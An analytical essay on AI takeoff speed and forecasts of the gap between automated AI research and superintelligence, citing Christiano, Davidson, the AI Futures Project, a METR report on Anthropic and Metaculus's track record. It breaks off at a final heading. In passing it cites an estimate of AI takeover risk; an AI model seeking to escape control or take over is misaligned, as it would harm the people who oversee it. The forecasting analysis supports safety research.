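People argued about the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, long before anyone tried to estimate r. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", made the case for a sudden jump in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He thought the central question was how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. His main evidence was human evolution. Our brains are only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and natural selection produced the difference in a few million years without ever-stronger selection pressure. He inferred that improvements to a mind don't seem to have steeply diminishing returns, at least around the human level. An AI could also copy itself, run on more chips and rewrite its own code, none of which our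 ancestors could do.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to this kind of argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it isn't surprising that they are bad at it, or that a small change in what evolution favoured made a huge difference. AI companies, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems useful. So before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has large effects.

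Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far above anything on record. He expected AI to have large effects earlier than Yudkowsky did, with no sudden break.

Christiano's view is therefore compatible with a short gap, because his test measures economic output, while the gap on Metaculus ends when a sufficiently capable system exists. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, the economy would not have had time to double first, but the result of his test could still be "slow" if factories and robots took years to catch up.

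Tom Davidson turned the gradual view into a model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The model is based on "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of human tasks, including research on chips and software, which makes effective compute grow faster. Davidson defined takeoff as the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was about three years.

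Davidson's central assumption was that this step takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute. His model updated an older forecast, and adding self-improvement moved the median date of AGI from 2053 to 2043. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, software efficiency improved by about 200% a year, while Davidson had assumed about 30%. Together with the growth in computing power, this meant that effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes just under four years even with no help from AI. The finding is mainly a reason to expect AGI sooner, but it also makes a ten-year takeoff less plausible.

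In later work at Forethought, Davidson considers what would happen if the chips stayed the same. If software progress alone could sustain the speed-up, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. This is the fastest route to superintelligence that most forecasters take seriously, since a lab can change its software much more quickly than anyone can build a chip factory. It requires that AI can take over all of AI research, that r is above 1 and that today's software is far from its limits. If any of these premises fails, progress can still speed up a lot, but the speed-up won't sustain itself for long.

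Even without a software explosion, AI labour is growing very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the total done by people. Once AI does about as much thinking as people do, research effort would grow at AI's pace, and the paper predicts a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

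### What could slow the loop down

Computing power is probably the most serious limit. Nobody knows whether a new training method works until it is tested, and large tests use a lot of chips. If a lab had a million AI researchers but only enough chips for a hundred large experiments a month, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips.

How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can substitute for more experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data could not settle which of two versions of their model was right. In one, labour and computing power were substitutes, so many more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier,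 they were complements, so extra researchers would soon be of little use.

Labs could also get around the limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests drawing better conclusions from small experiments, using more efficient software so that each experiment needs less compute, and moving to methods that need fewer experiments or none. These approaches seem plausible up to a point, but many tricks found on tiny models, such as those from the nanoGPT race, don't help large ones.

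Training time also limits the pace of progress, because a lab has to train a new model before it can benefit from most improvements, and a large training run can take months. In 2025 Davidson argued that retraining would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because more efficient software also shortens training. If training becomes four times as efficient, a lab can halve the length of a run and still put twice as much effective compute into it. Labs can also make large gains without starting from scratch, because the later stages of training build on an existing model. The need to retrain is a good reason to doubt that AI will improve beyond recognition in a few days, but it gives little reason to expect the gap to last ten years.

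Some steps also have to happen one after another, however many researchers there are. If AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster and the rest stays the same, research as a whole becomes only about nine times faster, because the unchanged 10% takes up nearly all the remaining time. That is far less than a hundredfold speed-up, but it would still fit ten years of progress into about 13 months.

Robots and factories are slower to improve than software. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, suggested in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that car factories could be converted to make robots, as governments converted factories in wartime. Until there were enough robots, superintelligent AI could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. This might work, but even wartime conversions took many months, and the superintelligence has to exist before it can run the factories.

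So physical limits could delay the strong benchmark and superintelligence as Metaculus defines it, since both include physical tasks, but they would hardly delay an AI that outthinks everyone without doing physical tasks.

Institutions may be slower still. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. A hospital, for instance, has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators before it benefits from a better model. Kapoor and his co-authors take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence.

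The best reply is that the feedback loop runs inside a few AI companies and doesn't need hospitals to adopt AI. These companies adopt their own models immediately and badly want the loop to work. Slow adoption elsewhere could still weaken the loop, because labs need revenue to pay for chips. But *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, by the economist Noah Smith, cites research on electrification and computerised machines to argue that adoption can go quickly once a technology becomes useful enough. On balance, slow institutions are a strong reason to expect a delay between superintelligence and its effects on most people's lives, but only a modest reason to expect a long gap before superintelligence.

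### The debate in November 2026

Christiano once argued for the slower view, but later became one of the most prominent people to warn that superintelligence could come very soon. He now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Three years earlier, in Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, his timelines were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

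One year from that interview is mid-November 2027, about ten weeks after the median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI as of mid-2026. If Christiano's fast scenario happened, the official gap could be close to zero, or superintelligence could arrive before anyone had finished running the tests for weak AGI.

According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he gave two recent reasons for changing his mind. AI had become very good at research in mathematics and computer science, and the evaluation group METR had reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. He stressed that this speedup had happened despite diminishing returns and limited computing power. That is fair evidence against the view that these limits have already stopped the loop. It is weaker evidence about a software-only explosion, because Anthropic was also adding chips.

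In lectures that month, Christiano asked what would happen if machine learning followed mathematics, where he thought AI had produced more advances in October than people had in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he called machine learning "messier" and more dependent on computing power. But he said it also gets far more attention and money, since automating it is a major goal of the leading labs. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) summarise his forecast as much faster progress within a year or two.

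The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extends the comparison with mathematics, arguing in an essay that AI research suits current models even better. A proof without new ideas may disappoint mathematicians, who want to understand things, but a lab is happy with any trick that makes training cheaper. Researchers can also check such a trick by measuring whether it works. Patel gives the transformer, the design behind modern language models, as an example of a discovery that needed persistence more than genius. A friend of his argues that people could have invented it two years earlier by combining ideas they already had. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but by 13 November he expected it by 2030 and thought it could plausibly come in 2027.

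He also estimated that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work per week as a person, because AI works about 10 times as fast and doesn't stop at night. A week has 168 hours, which is 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so the figure should be closer to 42. Both figures measure work done rather than discoveries, and a lab short of chips would make much less than 42 times the progress.

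One sceptical reader said he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and said GPT-6 still couldn't edit his videos. But he thought a model only has to be very good at machine-learning research, because that research will then fix its other weaknesses.

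Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of AI research is defining a good measure of progress. A lab that picks a bad one will get models that do well on that measure and badly at everything else. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters a new video game. He also described a study he had paid for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating artificial text, which takes skill in machine learning but no expertise in other fields.

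His reply is convincing for pretraining, where the measure has worked for years, but less so for open-ended work, such as running a project for months, where nobody has an equally good measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates "narrow" from "broad" ability because AI might get better at research benchmarks without getting better at most valuable work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on puzzle games than on automating whole workflows.

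Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepted much of the argument but thought the evidence for a software-only explosion was too thin. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil put the chance of one in the next three years at 10% to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for the full automation of work was 2040. Patel reports that the two didn't consider their probabilities hugely different. Both thought society needed a plan, which seems right because even a 10% chance is far too high to ignore.

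The sceptics' weakest claim is now that there is no sign of acceleration. Naam made it in September, more than a month before METR's report. But critics have raised reasonable doubts about the report. *Iron Makes Iron*, by Dean Ball of OpenAI, notes that Anthropic removed much of the data from the public version, and that others think the company's rapidly growing spending on computing power explains its progress. Salvaggio adds that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public.

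### Slowing down on purpose

All of these arguments assume that developers go as fast as they can. Christiano wants labs to pause improvements to their algorithms now, until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He fears that if they wait until an explosion is under way, a rival could steal the system they had paused, and the labs would then feel unable to stop.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law that would make labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the gap contained five generations of models, the four waits between them would add 8 to 12 months. In the table's fastest case, ten doublings would then take 28 to 32 months instead of 20. The real delay would be shorter, because a lab could continue its research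 with the older model while it waited.

One advantage of a fixed wait is that it matters most when progress is fastest. Ninety days adds little to a generation that takes two years, but it triples the length of one that takes six weeks.

Smith doubts that slowing down is worth much. He argues that if labs halved the pace of progress, an explosion due in 2028 would come in 2030, and one due in 2032 would come in 2037. He dismisses this as a few extra years. But a government that needs time to pass laws might value those years highly, especially if they came after weak AGI had made the problem obvious. Halving the pace throughout a 28-month gap would extend it to almost five years.

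Even if AI development slowed a lot, change might still feel fast. Rodriguez and Cox describe a plan by Kokotajlo to delay superintelligence. Under that plan, economic growth would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

Actual slowdowns have been much smaller. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue during the delay.

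## A model that computes the gap, and how its answers changed

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, built a simulation of AI research that includes this feedback loop. The user chooses the inputs, such as how fast a lab's computing power will grow, and the simulation calculates when AI will reach a series of milestones. Nobody knows the right inputs, so the forecasters run it many times with values drawn from a range, which gives a spread of dates. They then use their judgement to adjust the results for what they think the simulation leaves out.

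### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. For the coding stage, it uses a lab's computing power, its human staff, and how good AI is at coding and how quickly it is improving to calculate the date of Automated Coder (AC). AC is an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI speeds up research a little even before AC, so AI progress contributes somewhat to further progress.

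In the next stage, AI takes over the work that needs "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An AC can write the code for an experiment quickly, but people still have to decide which experiments are worth running, and the lab has a limited number of chips to run them on. The length of this stage depends on how much fast coding helps, how good AI's taste is when AC arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. The model then outputs the arrival date of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI that a lab would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

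After SAR, AI improves itself without human help. The first general milestone in this stage is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the simulation, this means it could automate 95% of American remote jobs after three months of preparation with a big technology company's resources. The last milestone is superintelligence, which is twice as far above the best humans as those humans are above the median professional.

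The speed of self-improvement depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the December 2025 version, with the median inputs of the forecaster Eli Lifland, taste improves more slowly. If nothing else improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the one before, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the growth equation. The older model behind *AI 2027* used r values of 1.6 and 2.8, so each doubling was roughly 30% shorter than the last. The newer model still gave a 38% chance that doublings would get shorter. It also includes growth in computing power, which keeps progress going even when better taste alone would not.

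### How the milestones relate to weak and strong AGI

None of these milestones matches the weak or strong benchmark. AC and SAR are about work inside an AI lab, so a system could reach either without being able to pass for human or play Montezuma's Revenge. A TED-AI would very probably pass all four weak tests and every strong test except perhaps assembling the model Ferrari. The simulation's superintelligence only has to be good at cognitive tasks, while Metaculus's also has to play top-level sport.

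The model's closest measure of the gap is the time from AC to superintelligence. In December 2025, the simulation with Lifland's inputs gave a 26% chance that this would take less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the simulation leaves out how AI could help design and make chips. His forecast was close to the Metaculus median of about 33 months in October 2025, although the two periods start and end at different points.

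In the model, the inputs that make AI arrive sooner also tend to make it improve faster afterwards. Among simulations that automated coding in 2027, 35% had doublings that shortened faster than in the *AI 2027* model, compared with 17% of all simulations. If this is right, an early weak AGI would probably leave less time to react than a late one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wasn't sure, because he thought that if coding were automated late, labs would have accumulated so many chips that the remaining progress could go extremely quickly.

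### The uplift calculation

The original model predicted AC from METR's time horizon, which is the length of the coding tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. The trouble is that nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. They preferred uplift, and gave a simple version of the calculation:

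months until AC = D × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

D is the number of months uplift minus one takes to double. The formula subtracts one because an uplift of 1x means AI gives no help.

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, 20x at AC, and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. This puts AC in May 2028. Other inputs give quite different dates:

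| Uplift now | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5 months | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |

The 4x comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026. The 1.04x and 1.2x are the ends of the range in a METR study of programmers. METR thought this range was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The difference between a 4% speed-up and a 20% one, which few engineers would notice, moves the answer by almost a year. The answer depends much less on the uplift required for AC; raising it from 20x to 32x, the median in the full model, adds three and a half months.

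The doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Staff had reported uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the latest model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly out of respect for other researchers who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

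His overall median for AC that August was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gives, partly because doublings get faster in the full model as AC approaches.

### How the forecasts moved

The table shows the median dates for full coding automation and what the forecasters expected to happen afterwards. The April 2025 dates are for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than AC.

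| Forecast made | Kokotajlo: coding | Lifland: coding | Later milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | The scenario has superintelligence within months of the superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | Lifland: 60% chance of superintelligence within three years of AC |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | TED-AI about 1.5 years sooner than in the previous forecast |
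| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | SAR around the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo) or about 2030 (Lifland) |
| 10 November 2026 | 2027 or sooner | 2027 or sooner | SAR in 2027; 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

The scenario in *AI 2027* was faster than its writers' median forecasts. *AI 2027* now includes a note explaining that 2027 was the single most likely year, not the median. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

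In December 2025 the forecast dates moved later, mostly because of corrections to the model. With Lifland's median inputs, the new version put the superhuman coder about five years later than the old one. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. The old estimate was too high because the model left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements and because a bug overstated the value of partial automation. Slower expected growth in labs' chips and staff added about a year, accounting for the chips needed to run experiments added another, and various changes to the inputs added one more. Lifland's own median moved by only about two years, because he had suspected that the old model contained unknown mistakes and had already chosen a later date than it gave.

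By April 2026, new evidence had moved the dates earlier again. METR (2026) had enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228, and the new version showed a faster trend, which the latest models continued. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one. At a steady doubling time of four months, that change alone brings AC forward by about six months.

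The August changes were smaller. The uplift, revenue and time-horizon methods gave similar dates, which encouraged the forecasters. But they had chosen many of the inputs to all three by judgement, and they admitted they might have favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. They also began to simulate the time a lab needs to retrain its models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. From then on, all their forecasts assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

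Kokotajlo's August medians for AC and SAR were about a year apart, but the individual forecasts were still very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The biggest reason for the November revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They examined computing budgets, staff surveys and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 people.

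METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists several versions of the estimate:

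| Method | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x, with 1.3x or 3x also plausible |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |

The lower figure for all developers may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

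METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

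The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors go faster. Anyone who relies on the 80% figure is therefore relying on METR's judgement, and METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. The redactions don't mean the estimate is wrong, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, agreed that the debate needs much more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones.

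### From a doubled pace to SAR in 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This fits METR's figures. If progress is 90% faster and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI made progress 72% faster. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the fastest of the group's, the probability of such a large effect by November was less than 4% in the August model.

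They tried several ways of working out what this meant for SAR:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7x by November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
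| Extend staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

These methods are less independent than they look, because most of them rely on data about the same company, and several on METR's estimate. The February result is also the least convincing, because it comes from the small fraction of simulations that happened to match the new number, and a simulation can match it for the wrong reasons. In the median case, those simulations assume that AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2x in May, the predicted dates became later. They looked for the fault in their August model but reached no firm conclusion.

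Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 in less than three months. The forecasts also imply a short time between SAR and TED-AI. A forecaster in the middle of the 35% to 65% range expects TED-AI around the end of 2027, the same year as SAR. In December 2025, by contrast, Lifland gave a 40% chance that getting from AC to superintelligence would take more than three years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than double the research labour. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. If compute isn't growing any faster, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so AI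 must be multiplying that labour by 4 to 9. Easy ideas also run out sooner when progress is fast, and Cotra's final estimate of the labour multiplier was about 10x.

The result depends a lot on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for two-thirds, the range would be about 3 to 5 instead of 4 to 9. Cotra noted that 10x was close to the roughly 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls in October, but METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

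Cotra's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's 2x from August. Hers covers all research labour, and AI probably helps more with coding than with the rest, so coding uplift should be at least as high. For uplift to have risen from 2x to 10x in under three months, uplift minus one would have had to double more than once a month. More likely, the August number was too low, METR's estimate is too high, or both. If 10x is right, the simple calculation gives AC in about April 2027.

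### Objections to the inputs

Staff surveys are a weak basis for the uplift method. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and noted that people struggle to estimate their own speed-up accurately. A METR survey from the same month (METR, 2026) found a median reported speed-up of 3x, but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of the work. The figures may differ because much of the extra code engineers write is not needed.

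Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate uplift, but reply that this doesn't affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration is growing. That is correct if staff always overstate the benefit by the same factor, but their enthusiasm could easily have grown as the models improved. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI increased the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x a year later, so the gain above 1x doubled in about seven months. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a seven-month doubling time would put AC in early 2029. The same respondents expected only 2.5x by March 2027, which implies a much slower trend.

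The shape of the curve can matter even more. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would come faster than the last. Replacing this with steady doublings delayed AC by five years, to 2034, though steady doublings at the faster recent rate gave 2030. He defended his assumption by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must at some point become infinite. His argument is sound, but it doesn't show that each doubling already comes faster than the last. Uplift has a finite target, so it is less sensitive to this choice. That is an improvement, but the result then depends heavily on today's uplift.

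dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that METR's data also fit a different curve well, with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and then progress 1.63 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, it would be speeding up progress by about 1.5x instead of 1.7x. Even 1.5x would surprise many people. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year.

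Progress can also speed up without AI doing the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A new technique of this kind may speed up progress temporarily, whereas automated research could keep increasing the pace.

### Objections to the structure

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts much of the evidence about AI research but objects to the step from SAR to TED-AI. An AI that is excellent at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or management before it could match experts in those fields, and collecting that data could take years. METR studied only how fast AI is automating AI research, so its report can't show whether this objection is correct.

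The AI Futures Project had already conceded part of the point by calling its translation from research ability to general ability very rough. Lifland also moved the dates in his December 2025 forecast later, partly because the simulation assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. These adjustments are reasonable but small compared with Tadepalli's objection. If he is right, SAR could arrive in 2027 and TED-AI several years later, making the last part of the gap much longer than in the model.

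Tadepalli also suspects that growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments explains some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute. If he is right, AI's share is below 80%, and the pace depends more on how many chips the company can buy. METR saw no sign of a serious shortage of experiment compute or data in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

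Tom Davidson, whose work on software explosions influenced this kind of model, wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that he had become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. Like Christiano, he noted that the speed-up came despite limited computing power, but he thought a shortage of chips could still slow progress later. His distinction between the two stages seems right, and it means that the new evidence is stronger support for an earlier start to self-improvement than for a short gap afterwards.

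Others doubt that AI is as capable in practice as the model's trends imply. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal OpenAI and Google data on the length of real tasks that AI completes. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks and often harder to check. The switch to coding uplift partly addresses this criticism, because uplift is meant to measure help with real work. But a lab can't observe uplift directly, and the staff reports it would use instead are much less objective than Naam's data.

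Even people who expect rapid progress disagree with the November dates. thezvi thought SAR in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

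## The record of the Metaculus crowd

Metaculus combines the judgement of hundreds of people, whereas the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend on that of a few. Enough of Metaculus's AI questions have resolved to check the crowd's accuracy, which three studies attempted between 2021 and 2023. Nearly all the questions in these studies came due before or soon after GPT-4's release, so the results describe an earlier period of AI.

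### Sixty-four questions in 2021

The earliest study appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2021 and covered 64 resolved questions. It used the community prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's life, because the answer is often obvious by the end.

For 41 of the questions, forecasters estimated the probability that some development would happen by a deadline, usually a few months away. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of these developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions unrelated, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been about 2.5%. This suggests that the crowd expected developments too soon. But the questions were related, since a few slow months for AI would make many developments miss their deadlines together, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. Some developments also missed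 their deadlines for reasons that had little to do with AI's abilities. In one case nobody seemed to have tried, and in another the researchers had met the technical target but hadn't submitted the result to a journal, as the question required.

Another 16 questions asked for a number. After the author reversed the scales on which a low number meant fast progress, eight results were higher than the crowd expected and eight were lower. But the crowd was overconfident. Only two of the true values fell between its quartiles, when about eight would have if it were well calibrated, and both were counts of published papers.

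For the last seven questions, the crowd forecast when an event would happen. Six of the events came before the crowd's median date, and five of those before its lower quartile. The crowd seems to have expected progress much too late, but there is another explanation.

### Why resolved dates make a crowd look late

A question about when something will happen normally resolves only once it has happened. At any given time, the resolved questions are therefore mostly those whose events happened soon, so even a perfectly calibrated crowd will seem to have predicted dates that were too late.

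Suppose a crowd forecasts ten events at the start of 2020. It thinks each one is equally likely to happen in any year from 2020 to 2039, so its median for all ten is the end of 2029. The crowd turns out to be exactly right: one event happens in 2021, one in 2023, one in 2025, and so on until 2039. Researchers who looked only at the resolved questions would find this:

| Researchers look at the end of | Resolved questions | Event came before the median | Event came after the median |
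|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2029 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2033 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 2039 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

In 2025 the crowd's forecasts would look much too late, because all three events came at least four years before its median forecast. That impression would fade only as the slower events happened, and it wouldn't disappear completely until the last question resolved.

The solution is to include the open questions and compare how many events the crowd expected by now with how many have happened. At the end of 2025, six of the twenty years had passed, so the crowd expected 30% of the ten events, or three. Three had happened, exactly as many as the crowd expected.

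The 2021 study makes the same correction. The crowd had given 11 of the 41 date questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Its probabilities implied that roughly six to eight of those 11 would resolve, but four did. Three of the other 30 had also resolved, but the crowd's quartiles don't show how many of those it expected. After the correction, the crowd looks slightly early instead of very late, though the sample is tiny. Slow administration may also explain part of the shortfall. A user who had written many of the AI questions promised to resolve up to 40 overdue ones within a few weeks, but 18 months later he still hadn't.

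The ARC-AGI-1 question shows how this selection works. It opened in July 2024 and resolved that December, when OpenAI announced o3. Metaculus lists a median forecast of July 2026 and a lower quartile of June 2025. A study of resolved questions that winter would have counted this forecast as much too late, but would have left out every date question from July 2024 whose event hadn't happened yet.

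Questions about a number on a fixed date don't have this problem, because they resolve no matter how fast progress is. They are therefore better evidence about the direction of the crowd's errors.

### How much better than knowing nothing

In 2023, staff at Metaculus scored the site's resolved AI questions, 64 with yes-or-no answers and 88 with a number or date. They averaged each forecast's score over the life of the question:

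| Forecast | Brier score (yes-or-no) | CRPS (number or date) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Lower is better for both scores. The Metaculus Prediction combined the forecasts differently, giving more weight to people with good records and then making the result more extreme. The last row shows the scores of someone who treats every possible answer as equally likely.

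On AI questions, the Metaculus community prediction scored 44% better than a forecast that assumes no knowledge when predicting numbers and dates, but only 17% better on yes-or-no questions, where its Brier score was 0.207 (lower is better). Metaculus staff gave these figures in reply to a forum user who had put the Brier score at 0.237 and called it close to random. They said the user's figure came from a small subset of the questions. They were right that 0.207 is clearly better than chance, but it is still poor by the site's standards, since the average across all subjects was 0.126.

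The crowd's score on yes-or-no questions is still consistent with good calibration. The staff ran a simulation that assumed every one of the crowd's probabilities was exactly right, and the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

Making the forecasts more extreme improved the score on yes-or-no questions but slightly worsened the CRPS on questions about numbers and dates. A staff member explained that the crowd was already overconfident on the questions it got most wrong. That agrees with the 2021 study, although the two samples share some questions.

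### Where the true value fell

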